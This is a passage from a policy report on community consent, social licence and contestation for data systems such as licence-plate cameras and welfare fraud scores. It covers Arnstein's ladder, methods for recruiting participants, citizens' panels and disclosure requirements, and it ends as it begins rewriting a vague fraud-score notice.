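# Community consent, social licence and the right to contest data systems: what meaningful participation requires in practice

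## What consent, social licence and contestation mean for a data system

A data system collects or combines data about people and is used to watch, sort or make decisions about them, with or without machine learning. Examples include cameras that read licence plates, scores that pick out welfare claimants for fraud checks, and databases that pool patients' health records. The deployer is the public body or company that puts the system into use. The affected group includes the people the system is used to watch, sort or make decisions about, and others who bear its consequences. Community consent, social licence and contestation are ideas about what a deployer owes that group and what the group can do if it objects.

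The affected group is usually larger than the list of people in the database. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory data stewardship* (2021), a framework drawn from more than 100 case studies, counts people who are missing from the data as well as those in it, and also the workers who collect and process it. (The institute calls all of them "beneficiaries", an odd name for someone under surveillance.)

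### Why individual consent is not enough

Suppose a city mounts 200 cameras over its main junctions. Each camera photographs every passing licence plate and stores the number, place and time for a year, and police officers can search the records. The city tries to rely on individual consent, as a clinic does when it asks a patient to sign a form. One resident, Dana, refuses. The camera has to read her plate before the software can tell that it is hers, so she can stay out of the system only if she stops driving. Her husband agrees, and because they share a car, his consent covers her journeys too. Most of the people who park outside the mosque on Fridays also agree. An officer can learn from their records when the congregation meets, so the members who refused gain very little.

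It is also unclear how many drivers must agree. If the city needs a yes from every driver, one refusal blocks the cameras for everybody. But if it goes ahead once most drivers have agreed, Dana is on camera without having consented, and the city is no longer relying on individual consent.

European data protection law mostly does not rely on individual consent for video surveillance. The European Data Protection Board (2026), in a summary of its guidance, names legitimate interest and public task as the most likely legal grounds for cameras, and leaves consent for "rather exceptional cases". Individual consent also falls short when an organisation re-uses data it collected for another purpose. Verhulst, Sandor and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Data Re-use in Developing Countries*, object that it gives people little information, reduces a complicated choice to yes or no, and leaves out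 how the re-use affects a community as a whole.

### Four things that people confuse

Legal authority is the deployer's power under the law to run the system. Individual consent is a person's agreement to the use of their own data. Community consent is a group's agreement, given through a process its members recognise, such as a local referendum or a decision by a body they accept as acting for them. It amounts to informed public consent when the group agrees before deployment, knows the purpose, risks and alternatives, and is free to refuse. Social licence is continuing public acceptance of an activity, with no signed agreement or fixed date.

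Legal authority, consent and social licence can each exist without the others. A city may have a valid ordinance authorising its cameras and still face a furious public. Residents may approve the cameras in a referendum but turn against them two years later, on learning that officers use them to pursue parking fines. The system has then lost its social licence, even though the vote remains valid. A popular system can also be illegal. The best-known data case of lawful authority without acceptance is care.data, an English scheme to extract family doctors' records. Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015) concluded from it, in *The social licence for research*, that legal authority does not necessarily bring social legitimacy.

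How much acceptance a social licence requires is less settled. Edinburgh Law School's *Social licence in health research* (2021) does not require every member of a community to agree, but looks for "sufficiently strong and good reasons for general community support". This demands more than approval, since people can approve of something for bad reasons or because nobody told them what it does. Frank Vanclay, a scholar of social impact assessment, stays closer to plain approval, but insists that the community grants the licence and that a company cannot simply declare that it has one. *Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'* (Vanclay, 2026) also warns that although open protest shows that a licence is missing, the absence of protest does not show that one exists, which matters a good deal for data systems.

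### From mines to medical records

The term "social licence" is usually traced to Jim Cooney, a mining executive who used it at a World Bank conference in March 1997. *The Social Licence to Operate*, a study of the term's uses, recounts that Cooney had noticed that communities near mines in developing countries, sometimes with help from international campaigners, could disrupt a mine or impose serious costs on it. A permit from the central government did not protect the company from this. In *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'* (2017), Cooney pointed out that the idea began inside the industry as a way to think about political and social risk, but that opponents of mining now treat it as a principle of their own.

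Others used the phrase before Cooney. Vanclay found it in a doctoral thesis on colleges from May 1996, in a speech by a Shell director that June and in a remark by the head of an Australian bank that August, each time used as if it were already familiar. The shorter "licence to operate" is older. The director of a British inquiry into the future of companies remembered hearing it in 1992 from a former managing director of BP, who described it as current in the extractive industries. So the story of a mining origin is true only in the looser sense that managers in oil, mining and chemicals were sharing the idea some years before Cooney's talk.

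An admission from December 1996, which Vanclay reprints, shows what they meant by it. The deputy chairman of the mining company BHP told a newspaper that a company needed a "social licence", or broad community consent, and that BHP had gone wrong at the Ok Tedi river in Papua New Guinea. He said BHP's people had talked to the communities along the river without listening carefully enough, and had paid too little attention to the group living where the sediment was worst. BHP had settled with the landholders out of court that June.

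Carter and colleagues applied the idea of social licence to medical records, and noted that others had already compared mining for minerals with mining for data. They also drew on earlier work by the sociologist Everett Hughes on the licence that society grants to a profession. *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026), a Swiss study of people's willingness to donate data, credits a 2018 work by Leonard with extending the concept to data-driven applications and AI. Verhulst and colleagues want a social licence to complement individual consent when organisations re-use data. They allow the licence to be a written contract, which makes it similar to what this report calls community consent.

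The comparison with mining is weak in one respect, because data systems are harder to notice than mines. Villagers can see a mine and block the road to it, so a mining company without a social licence tends to find out quickly. People whose records a ministry has pooled may never learn of it, and Verhulst and colleagues observe that people often cannot influence, or even know about, an organisation's re-use of their data. A deployer without a social licence may therefore hear no objections for years and mistake the silence for approval.

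### Arnstein's ladder

Accepting a system is different from having influence over it. The standard reference on influence is still Sherry Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a United States federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and her exasperation with the programme is evident. She defined citizen participation as citizen power, meaning a redistribution that lets people without power help to set goals, allocate money and run programmes. She sorted what officials called participation into eight rungs, grouped into three bands.

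| Band | Rung | What residents get |
|---|---|---|
| Nonparticipation | 1. Manipulation | Seats on a rubber-stamp committee that officials use to gain support |
| | 2. Therapy | Sessions that try to correct the residents and leave the programme alone |
| Tokenism | 3. Informing | Facts that flow one way, from officials to residents |
| | 4. Consultation | Surveys, meetings and hearings, with no assurance that the answers will count |
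| | 5. Placation | Seats from which to give advice, while officials keep the right to decide |
| Citizen power | 6. Partnership | Shared decisions, under rules that neither side can change alone |
| | 7. Delegated power | A majority of seats, or a veto, over a particular plan |
| | 8. Citizen control | Full charge of a programme or institution |

Arnstein used "tokenism" to describe participation in which people may hear and speak but have no power to make anyone heed them. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, residents of a neighbourhood that was half black and half white asked why officials had proposed four small playgrounds for the white part and two for the black part. A city official gave a long explanation about costs per square foot. Most of the residents did not follow it, and they endorsed the plan. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's grant application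 and rewrote its section on participation. They won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own organisation and staff, and the right to review every plan before it went to the city council. Arnstein counted only about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities with any significant sharing of power, and in all but one of those it came from angry demands by residents.

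She acknowledged the ladder's limits. Neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, real programmes might need 150 rungs, and the same practice can fit several of them. Her cases also show that participation on a low rung is not always a sham. In Denver, planners had decided that poor residents needed lessons in shopping because local storekeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that those storekeepers also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners dropped the lessons in favour of new credit institutions.

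That case is a reason to distinguish consultation from token consultation. In consultation, the deployer asks people for their views but keeps the decision. Consultation is token when it had no real chance of changing the decision, a narrower definition than Arnstein's tokenism and one that would not cover Denver. A named body outside the deploying agency or management has a binding say when a rule forbids the use of a system without that body's agreement. Most later schemes for data are based on Arnstein's ladder. The one that the Ada Lovelace Institute uses runs from informing people, through consulting, involving and collaborating with them, to empowering them. It omits Arnstein's two lowest rungs, so it does not describe rubber-stamp committees.

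### Contestation

All of this assumes a deployer who is willing to ask. Contestation starts with someone other than the deployer, who demands that those responsible justify, correct or end a decision or a system. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of contestation on 43 real disputes, leaving out manifestos and general online complaint because these make no concrete demand of anyone in particular. It distinguishes contestation from user feedback, which offers input without a direct challenge, and from what it calls algorithmic resistance, in which people dodge or subvert a system without calling anyone to account. A driver who reports through the city's website that a camera is out of focus is giving feedback, while one who takes back roads to avoid the camera is engaging in algorithmic resistance. A driver who writes to the police chief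 demanding that the department delete a year of records and explain why it kept them is contesting the system, and the chief has to answer or be seen not to answer.

Recourse is easy to mistake for contestability because deployers often present recourse as a remedy. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate the two by what a person wants to change. Recourse aims to change a future decision. For example, a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have led to an interview, and looks for one. Contestability concerns a past decision, and gives the applicant grounds to demand that the employer revoke it. Recourse presupposes that the decision was sound and leaves it to the applicant to change. It therefore relies on facts about things a person can alter, while contesting a decision often relies on facts about things they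 cannot, such as race or age. Learning that they would have had an interview if they were white doesn't help an applicant get the next one, but it gives them very good grounds for a complaint.

Huang and Grote apply contestability only to individual decisions. They treat whether a system should be used at all as a separate question of justification, and place the burden of proof on the developers and the deciding authority. Pi and colleagues also count challenges to whole systems as contestation. This broader usage suits data systems better, because a driver can get one record deleted and still be recorded by the same camera the next morning.

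### Do elections already supply consent?

Some people think that most of this apparatus is unnecessary in a democracy. Voters choose a council, the council or its officials buy the cameras, and voters who dislike the cameras can choose another council. The classic statement of this view is the United States Supreme Court's 1915 judgment in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*. Colorado had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 per cent, and a property owner complained that it had not had a hearing. Justice Holmes wrote for the Court that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it is impracticable to give each of them a direct voice, and that they are protected by "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". He distinguished cases in which a small number of people are exceptionally affected, each on individual grounds, and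 said that those people do have a right to a hearing.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, makes a modern version of the argument. He holds that wider participation in decisions about AI meets no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions and uses resources in ways that create injustices. He also argues that it produces its own moral blind spots and is the wrong answer to the injustices that prompt calls for it. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Supporters of participation accept some of this. *Power to the People* (2022), which defends participatory AI, accepts that democratic institutions and laws are the better place to settle some values and norms, and warns that organisations will use participation to co-opt their critics. Arnstein herself listed the objections to community control, including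 cost, fragmented services and opportunists within the community, and said nobody should take them lightly.

On the other side, *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that people whom AI systems affect should be able to deliberate on how deployers use data, what goals the algorithms serve and how people can get redress. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a Montréal doctoral thesis, argues the same for cities that use AI in public space. The most concrete argument is much older. Arnstein quotes Adam Walinsky's reply to Daniel Patrick Moynihan's claim that city councils represent the community. Bedford-Stuyvesant, in New York, had 450,000 people, as many as the whole of Cincinnati. Although its residents could vote throughout, the area received no urban renewal money in the programme's first fifteen years and needed a lawsuit to get its first member of Congress, in 1968.

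Much of the disagreement depends on facts about the particular system. Holmes was setting a constitutional minimum for a tax that affected every property owner in Denver alike, and owners in the same position can defend one another at the polls. His argument is strong if the council debates the cameras, votes on them and spreads them evenly over the city. It is weaker if the police department buys them from its budget without a vote, or puts most of them in two neighbourhoods that the rest of the city can always outvote. For a company's system there may be no vote, only whatever regulation legislators have passed. Once a system singles out individuals, as a fraud score does, Holmes's exception begins to support a hearing. Giving the affected group a separate say does not end disagreement, though. When Mushkani had Montréal residents rate and discuss pictures of streets, discussion brought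 them closer on some criteria but left them divided on others, so somebody still had to decide.

### The order of tasks

A deployer who takes these ideas seriously has six tasks: involve, inform, decide, monitor, hear challenges and, if necessary, stop. Involvement comes first because, as Arnstein saw in Model Cities, people who are informed late in the planning have little chance to change the plan. In the camera city, officials would find out whom the cameras affect and bring those people in before choosing a supplier. Before deployment, they would then publish an impact report setting out what the system does, what it costs, what its risks are and who bears them. Whoever has the power to decide would approve or refuse the cameras, whether or not someone outside the police has a binding say. Approval would come with a use policy, a set of written rules on who may search the records, for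 what purposes, and how long the city keeps them.

After that, the city has to monitor whether officers follow the policy and whether residents still accept the cameras, and it has to respond to people who challenge a search or the whole network. The last task is stopping, but the city has to prepare for it when it approves the system, by adopting a stop rule, a condition set in advance under which it must pause or end the system. Agreeing on that condition will be much harder two years later, when the contract is signed and detectives are used to searching the records.

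## Deciding whom to involve and by what method

### Mapping the affected group

A deployer can identify most of the people affected by following the data from its collection to the moment when someone acts on it. Suppose a city of 500,000 adults plans to score its 10,000 housing-benefit claimants for fraud risk and send investigators to the 1,000 with the highest scores. The system would also use the records of partners, lodgers and landlords who have claimed nothing. Front-line staff would be affected too, because investigators would have to work from the list and clerks would have to tell claimants why a payment has stopped, possibly without knowing the reason themselves. If 750 of the 1,000 people investigated have done nothing wrong, those 750 would bear most of the harm.

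Nobody can name the 750 in advance, so they are easy to leave out. The city can instead ask people who have had a similar experience, either because its investigators wrongly pursued them under the old arrangements or because a similar score wrongly flagged them in another city. It should also ask who is missing from the data, because a mapping exercise that starts from the database will never find those people. Connected by Data, a British organisation that works on public participation in decisions about data, points out in *Giving communities a powerful say in public sector data and AI projects* that people may not benefit from research because key datasets leave them out.

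Involving only individuals is not enough when outsiders can learn something about a whole group from data about some of its members. The best-known case involves the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe in the Grand Canyon. In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from members of the tribe, many of whom hoped for help with diabetes, which was common in the tribe. The donors signed a form that described a study of the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors from Asia. The tribe found out in 2003, after a member, Carletta Tilousi, attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university's governing board settled, paying $700,000 to 41 members and returning the blood.

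Part of the problem was ordinary bad consent, since few donors can have read "behavioral/medical disorders" as covering ancient migration. A better form would not have fixed the rest. Havasupai tradition holds that the people originated in the canyon, so a paper that traces them to Asia contradicts that tradition for every member, including those who never gave blood. Findings about inbreeding also concern the whole tribe. Refusing to take part therefore did not protect a member from these findings, and donors had no standing to agree for everyone else. The researchers needed to ask the tribe as well as the donors, and its council could have answered. Indigenous peoples generally claim authority over data about them as peoples, which is a stronger claim than a right to take part. Housing-benefit claimants have no council, so the city has to find another way to reach them.

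### Three ways of finding participants

A deployer can invite everyone, ask organisations to speak for their members, or choose participants by lottery. In 2026 the British government used all three methods for a national digital identity that people would carry on their phones. Prime minister Keir Starmer had announced the scheme in September 2025 as compulsory for anyone proving a right to work, but the government dropped that requirement in January 2026.

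The open invitation was an eight-week public consultation that closed on 5 May. Anyone who cares enough to answer can do so, including people whose stake the officials had not thought of, but this method misses people who never hear of the consultation or who assume that nobody will read their reply. When Nesta, a British innovation foundation, asked members of the public about government consultations, few knew how they worked, and one suspected that "only the savvy people would know" about them (*AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report*, 2025). For a fraud score, an open invitation would probably bring in privacy campaigners, a landlords' association and some angry taxpayers, while claimants afraid of drawing the benefits office's attention would have a good reason to stay away.

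Representatives are quicker to assemble and usually know the subject. The Cabinet Office's *Business and civil society leaders brought together to help build digital ID* (2026) announced in June that the government had brought in senior figures from both sectors to advise on the scheme. This method misses people who belong to no organisation. People who are wrongly flagged seldom belong to one, since most of them have never met. Members of an organisation can also hardly hold their representative to account if they cannot find out what was said. In July a minister confirmed that the minutes of an advisory group scrutinising the scheme would stay unpublished, according to The News International's *UK confirms digital ID watchdog will operate in ‘secret’, sparking backlash* (2026).

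Selection by lot, or sortition, is meant to avoid both problems. The organisers invite people at randomly chosen addresses, then select from those who volunteer so that the final group matches the population on criteria such as age, sex and region. The UK government's *People's Panel on Digital ID* describes this procedure for a panel of up to 120 people, with criteria that covered attitudes as well as demography. This prevents anyone from buying a seat or packing the panel with supporters. But SC Media's *UK government's digital ID panel seeks public input* reports that the organisers wrote to 36,000 households, about 300 for every seat, so the panel was drawn from people willing to spend two weekends and three evenings discussing digital ID. Matching them to the population by age and region does not make them typical in that respect. Selecting on attitudes helps somewhat, because it stops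 enthusiasts or opponents from filling the panel.

A lottery of addresses also misses people without one. That matters for an identity scheme, because people who sleep rough are among those most likely to lack documents. The government partly covered the gap by running separate sessions for what it called seldom-heard voices before the panel met. The outside group that advised on the panel's design also included the chief executive of Crisis, a charity for homeless people. Most serious exercises combine recruitment methods like this, so it helps to ask which people each method leaves for the others to recruit.

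### Why a lottery needs reserved places

The lottery's main weakness is that it can leave out small groups. The city's 10,000 claimants make up 2 per cent of its adults, so a random draw of 120 people would include 2.4 claimants on average. Each seat has a 98 per cent chance of going to someone else, so the chance of a panel with no claimants is 0.98^120, or roughly one in eleven. Such a panel would discuss a benefits system without anyone who claims from it. About 31 per cent of panels would have one claimant or none.

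| Group | Share of adults | Expected seats out of 120 | Chance of no seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group of 25,000 | 5% | 6 | 0.2% |
| All 10,000 claimants | 2% | 2.4 | 9% |
| A group of 5,000 | 1% | 1.2 | 30% |
| The 750 wrongly flagged | 0.15% | 0.18 | 84% |

These figures assume that everyone accepts an invitation equally readily. If claimants volunteer half as often as other people, their share of the pool falls to about 1 per cent, and the chance that the panel includes none of them rises from 9 per cent to about 30. Matching the panel to the population on age, sex and region does not help, because it does not control how many claimants are chosen. Enlarging the panel helps only slowly. Even if claimants accepted as readily as everyone else, the city would need 228 members to cut the chance of having no claimants to 1 per cent, and it would most likely have only four or five, spread across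 two dozen tables.

The cheaper remedy is to reserve places. The city might keep ten of its 120 seats for claimants, and fill some of those with people whom investigators have wrongly pursued. Ten claimants are enough to disagree with one another, whereas a lone claimant among homeowners becomes the spokesperson for poor people, whether they like it or not. But claimants would then hold 8 per cent of the seats while making up 2 per cent of the population, so the panel's overall vote would no longer estimate the view of the city. The city should therefore count claimants' votes separately from the other members' votes and publish both results.

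Nesta held separate sessions for the affected group when it assessed Magic Notes, a tool that records and summarises social workers' meetings. The assessment involved 101 people chosen to reflect the British public and another 36 who were receiving social care. Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* reports that 83 per cent of the public group and 75 per cent of those receiving care felt positive about the tool. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 36 people receiving care, it would have had to be about 16 points to be significant, so this is weak evidence that the two groups agree. The discussions were more informative. People receiving care were more likely to complain that social workers' existing handwritten notes were inaccurate, and they wanted to test and check the tool's summaries themselves. A general panel with only two or three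 people receiving care might not have raised either point.

### Surveys and public meetings

Once a deployer knows whom to involve, the choice of method depends on what it wants to find out. A survey is the best way to find out how many people hold a view. A random sample of 2,000 normally gives a figure within about two percentage points of the truth, while a panel of 120 can be off by nine. A survey asks everyone the same questions and usually takes each person a few minutes, so surveying one or two thousand people costs far less than bringing a hundred together for several days.

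A survey cannot establish whether people would accept a system that nobody has described to them. Bangor University's *Mandatory digital ID cards abandoned* (2026) reports that 57 per cent of respondents to an Ipsos poll in August 2025 supported a national identity card. When the government announced its scheme a month later, almost three million people signed a petition against it, and the scheme polled badly. Bangor University attributes this reaction to the word "mandatory". The August respondents had approved of a general idea, and many of them had also told Ipsos that they worried about data security and how the government would carry it out, which the headline figure did not show.

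A council can also make the opposite mistake of treating general distrust of AI as opposition to a particular tool. In *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision*, Kathy Peach of Nesta cites polling in which 41 per cent of the British public called AI in the public sector dangerous or unproven and 29 per cent called it transformative. A council that rejected note-taking software because of these figures would have turned down a tool that most of Nesta's participants came to like. Questions about "AI" or "surveillance" in general measure broad attitudes, which are worth knowing, but a council has to decide whether to use a specific product for a specific purpose.

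A public meeting takes an evening, a hired hall and some staff time. Officials present the plan and whoever turns up can question them. Residents can raise things that no questionnaire would have asked about, as the poor residents of Denver did when they told Arnstein's planners that the overpriced local shops also gave them credit. A meeting can also reveal objections and often the reasons for them, but it cannot measure how many people outside the room agree. An evening meeting in English excludes night-shift workers and people who do not speak English, and a few confident speakers can use up most of the time.

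### Citizens' juries and panels

In a citizens' jury or panel, a small group of people, normally chosen by lot, considers evidence and arguments and then makes recommendations. Juries usually have a dozen to two dozen members and panels or assemblies up to a hundred or more, though organisers use the names loosely. The method suits questions that involve a trade-off, such as how much privacy to give up for convenience, where people's immediate answers are of little use. The People's Panel on Digital ID shows that the method takes a lot of work and can guarantee little.

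The panel met seven times in May and June 2026, in three evening sessions on Zoom and two weekends in Birmingham. Ipsos designed and ran the sessions and was to write the report. The minister James Frith, answering a parliamentary question, put the panel's expected cost at about £630,000 (Frith (2026), in *Proof of Identity*), which is £5,250 for each of 120 members. Members heard from experts, questioned officials and worked towards shared recommendations on a scheme that was by then voluntary.

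An Oversight Group of nine outsiders, including members of both houses of Parliament and specialists in deliberation and data, was to comment on the sampling, the framing of the issues and the briefing materials. This matters because whoever writes the briefing can steer the result. But the UK government's *Oversight Group for People’s Panel on Digital ID Terms of Reference* (2026) made the group purely advisory, chaired by a minister or senior official, and left every decision about the process to the government. Michael B., a panel member from London who had arrived strongly opposed to digital ID and softened somewhat, told Lee (2026), in *Brits picked to help shape digital IDs reveal what they really think*, that the government had dwelt on the benefits and paid less attention to what had gone wrong in other countries. He cited Estonia, which had to reissue hundreds of thousands of cards.

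The panel finished on 21 June. Four weeks later the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, signalled that he would scrap the scheme. According to PoliticsHome's *Confusion In Whitehall Over Burnham Plan To Scrap Digital ID* (2026), he described the decision as "reprioritisation", with the money to go towards lower tax on energy bills. The same article put spending on the policy so far at about £15 million. Nothing in Burnham's explanation came from the panel. In *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop and Rutter said that the people consulted "may now feel that their time was rather wasted".

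The panel's defenders can fairly say that a change of prime minister would have defeated any method, but the criticism of the panel's timing is more telling. The magazine spiked objected in March, in *Labour is manufacturing consent for digital ID* (2026), that the government had announced the policy before consulting anybody. Dunlop and Rutter, who have little in common with spiked, also thought that the government had added consultation at the end when it should have been part of preparing the policy. By the time 120 people met in Birmingham to discuss how to build a digital identity, the government had already chosen its completion date. Spiked's other objection, that the petition had already shown what people thought, is weaker. Three million signatures show how strongly some people feel, but they leave out most of the adult population, and the signatories were objecting to a compulsory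 scheme that the government had since given up.

Nesta's exercises were smaller and had more visible effects. In 2025 it assessed two AI tools already in development or use, using what it calls an AI Social Readiness Assessment. Groups of about eight people met online or in person, watched short videos about AI and then the tool, discussed its benefits and risks, and voted on it and on the safeguards they wanted. The first tool was Consult, which a government team called i.AI built to sort the replies to public consultations into themes. Of its 144 participants, 67 per cent thought that Consult would improve consultations, but only 45 per cent said that the benefits outweighed the risks, and 29 per cent said the opposite. More than three-quarters remained worried that somebody could manipulate the underlying model, even after hearing what i.AI planned to do about it.

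Nesta turned the results into a public label for each tool and a list of recommendations, and says both developers accepted all of them. That is a better record than most panels have, though the recommendations for Consult were not very demanding. They included exploring alternatives to OpenAI's model, reducing the risk of manipulation and counting the tool's running costs, and i.AI replied that it was already testing other models. None was to abandon the tool. The provision most worth copying is that the label lapses if i.AI removes the step in which a human checks the themes, or lets the tool recommend decisions. Nesta's report then calls for a new assessment and renewed public acceptance. A city could attach the same condition to its fraud score, so that approval for a tool that ranks files would not carry over to one that stops payments.

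The consultation on Magic Notes again came late. More than 100 councils were already piloting the tool when Nesta's participants first heard of it, and some participants asked why nobody had consulted the public sooner. Their conditions, such as asking for consent at each meeting and taking care when using the tool with victims of abuse, could still improve how councils used it, but whether councils should have it at all was largely settled.

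A panel can also follow a wider consultation, which makes it less dependent on the organisers' idea of what the issues are. In a trial that Demos, another think tank, ran with partners in the London borough of Camden, more than 1,200 residents first answered an open question about what would matter most to them if they needed care. Then 41 of them, chosen by lot to reflect the borough, met for three online sessions that started from those priorities. Residents therefore set the agenda, but the lottery could only choose among people who had answered the question, so any gaps in the first stage carried over to the panel.

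### Standing groups and co-design

A standing advisory board can follow up on promises and review new uses of a data system long after a jury would have reported and disbanded. The same members meet for years, so they learn the system well enough to notice when an answer is evasive. However, the board cannot speak for the wider population, and the longer its members serve, the friendlier they become with officials and the less they resemble the public. Fixed terms are the usual precaution against this. The University of Edinburgh has publicised a proposal for a standing citizens' assembly on AI, which would combine a board's permanence with the random selection of members.

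Scotland has tried something similar on a large scale with benefit claimants. When it took over some benefits from the British government, it recruited Experience Panels from people who had claimed them. Most members joined in 2017 through a random sample of existing claimants, and others answered an open invitation in the press and on social media. According to the project's closing report, the Scottish Government's *Social Security Experience Panels*, over 2,400 people joined in six years. They gave more than 14,000 responses to some 70 surveys, and over 1,000 of them took part in interviews and focus groups. Sampling from claimants instead of all adults removes the problem of the 2 per cent, and a deployer that already holds a list of the people it scores can do the same.

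The Scottish Government concludes that the panels met their aim of helping to design the new system. It was judging its own project, and only 206 members answered its final feedback survey, presumably those who had stayed interested. Still, the scale of the work suggests that it was more than a token exercise, and staff who built the benefits said they valued it.

Co-design goes into more detail than any panel. People who will use a system or live under it work with its designers on drafts and prototypes, try them out, and return once the designers have revised them. In the fraud-score city, claimants might rewrite the letter that tells someone about an investigation, while investigators work out what information they need on screen to overrule a score. Co-design takes weeks or months of designers' time and involves perhaps ten or twenty participants. The Scottish panels did a little of this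 with their own research: officials tried out a draft questionnaire on a group of members before sending it to everyone, and the members told the officials to take time to build trust.

Co-design can settle how a system should work, but it is a poor way to decide whether to have one, because everyone in the room has agreed to help build it. Claimants who think the city should not score them at all will either stay away or end up working on details such as the wording of a letter. Co-design also has less scope than it used to. Nesta says it moved its own work to the point of deployment because a handful of companies now make the general-purpose models on which most other AI tools run, leaving the public little influence over the early stages. A council that buys such a tool can still change the templates, the checks and the rules for use, but not the model.

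For the fraud score, a sensible sequence would be to interview claimants and staff first, then ask a panel with reserved places whether to proceed and on what terms, and begin co-design only if the answer is yes. Surveys at the start and a year after launch would show what everyone else thinks.

### Pay, access and fatigue

Organisers can choose the right people and still lose them for practical reasons. Someone who works weekends in a shop would have lost four days' wages by attending the People's Panel. Unpaid participation therefore filters out people on low incomes, whom many data systems monitor most closely. Paying 120 members £500 each would cost £60,000, less than a tenth of what that panel cost. For benefit claimants, a payment may count as income and reduce what they receive, and it could even set off a fraud investigation, so organisers should settle the matter with the benefits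 office before inviting anyone.

Organisers also have to budget for language support and access. Interpreters have to be in the small-group discussions as well as the plenary, because the small groups are where people change their minds. Organisers should translate the briefing before the first session, so that nobody spends the weekend catching up. Online sessions help people who cannot travel, but they shut out those without a device or a quiet room. People without devices were among those with most at stake in a digital identity scheme. Some people will not speak about their experience in front of strangers whatever the arrangements, as the British government acknowledged when it set up its separate sessions. A woman who fled a violent partner, for example, is unlikely to tell seven people she has just met that she fears a licence-plate search could be used to find her.

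Consultation fatigue especially affects small groups. If the benefits office, the health service and the university all want to hear from the same few hundred wrongly accused claimants, those people will have to recount a painful experience several times. Scotland's panel members were unpaid, and from 2019 the government had to recruit again to replace inactive members and fill gaps among under-represented groups. As precautions, it limited the registration form to contact details and what was needed to confirm eligibility, and published more than 100 reports and visual summaries so that members could see what had come of their answers. A deployer can also reduce the burden by reading what people have already told others.

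### Whether an informed panel still stands for the public

Even a well-run panel is open to the objection that its members stop resembling the people they stand for as they learn about the subject, although that learning is what makes them valuable. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that if a panel's considered view differs from the public's, following the panel means asking everyone else to defer to conclusions whose reasoning they have not been through. Biometric Update's *UK digital ID consultation advances to 120-member People's Panel* quotes an official running the panel as saying that the idea was for its members to "represent the whole of the UK". That was roughly plausible when the panel began, but by the end its 120 members knew far more about digital identity than their neighbours did.

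The change in opinion can be large. Among the people who assessed Consult, the proportion who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 34 to 45 per cent during the process. Purser (2026), in *Beyond Digital ID*, cites an exercise in which 100 Londoners spent four days considering the use of health records. By the end, 97 per cent wanted health and care bodies to join up identifiable data to improve care. Purser, a consultant, offers this as a reason to hold more panels, and calls parents' resistance to a single identity number for children a "reflex" that a panel can shift. This is worrying, because the parents may have a point and an organiser who has already decided which way opinion should move is running a campaign.

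Purser's other example, Ireland's repeal of its constitutional ban on abortion, is more useful than she makes it. In 2017, 23 per cent of people in Ireland supported legal abortion in all circumstances, and a year after a citizens' assembly had reported, voters repealed the ban by two to one. Comparing these figures cannot show how many minds the assembly changed, because many people who wanted the ban lifted did not want abortion to be legal in every case. But the process does show a good division of labour. The assembly worked through the question and made recommendations, and then the whole electorate decided, including everyone who had ignored the assembly or disagreed with it.

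The standard defence of panels comes from James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised deliberative polling, the method that Nesta uses. Fishkin argues that a panel is meant to differ from the public, because a deliberative poll estimates what people would think if they had a proper chance to consider a question, whereas an ordinary poll records what they think when they have hardly considered it. This is a good defence of using panels for advice. A council can use a panel to find out whether objections to a camera network rest on a misunderstanding or get stronger as people learn more, which hardly any other method can show.

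The reply fails as a claim about consent, because people have not agreed to something just because they would agree to it after four days of briefing. Nesta's page makes this mistake when it says that 83 per cent of "the public" felt positive about Magic Notes. The figure describes 100 people at the end of a guided discussion, and most of the public had never heard of the tool. The deployer can reduce the problem by publishing the members' views from before and after, along with the briefing materials, and by giving most weight to the members' reasons and conditions, which outsiders can examine. A resident who was not on the panel has no reason to care that 83 per cent of it approved, but she may well be persuaded by learning that it insisted on her right to refuse the recording, provided the council tells her she has that right.

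## What people must be told before their consent counts as informed

People can consent only to what they know about. In 2023 Tools for Humanity and its partners scanned Kenyans' irises with a device called the Orb and gave people the cryptocurrency Worldcoin in return. Operators often accepted the terms on users' behalf. Civil society groups sued, and the High Court of Kenya held in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) that the consent was not free, specific or informed. The judge said that before people agree, they must understand which data the company collects, why, how it will use and share them, what the risks are, and that they can withdraw at any time.

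That list may be enough for one person deciding whether to look into a scanner. Informed public consent needs a longer list, because a group deciding whether its city should have a system at all would also have to pay for the system and live with its mistakes.

| What to disclose | How it can change the answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Drivers who accept cameras for finding stolen cars may refuse them for parking fines |
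| Data used | A claimant may accept a check of her own file but object to a search of her lodger's |
| Who gets access | A migrant family may refuse any system that immigration officers can search |
| Vendor and contract terms | A city locked in for five years cannot act on a change of mind |
| Full cost | A cheap licence may need expensive staff |
| Error rates by group | A low average can hide a high rate for the people being asked |
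| Evidence of benefit | The system may find little that staff would have missed |
| Alternatives, including no system | More investigators or better lighting may do the same job |
| How to object or leave | If nobody can opt out, the vote before deployment is the only chance to refuse |

### Rewriting a vague notice

Suppose the city with the housing-benefit fraud score prints this on its claim form: "We use advanced analytics to protect public funds. We may share information with trusted partners where the law allows." Both sentences may be true, but a claimant could not learn from them that the city scores her. A notice she could decide on would be longer:

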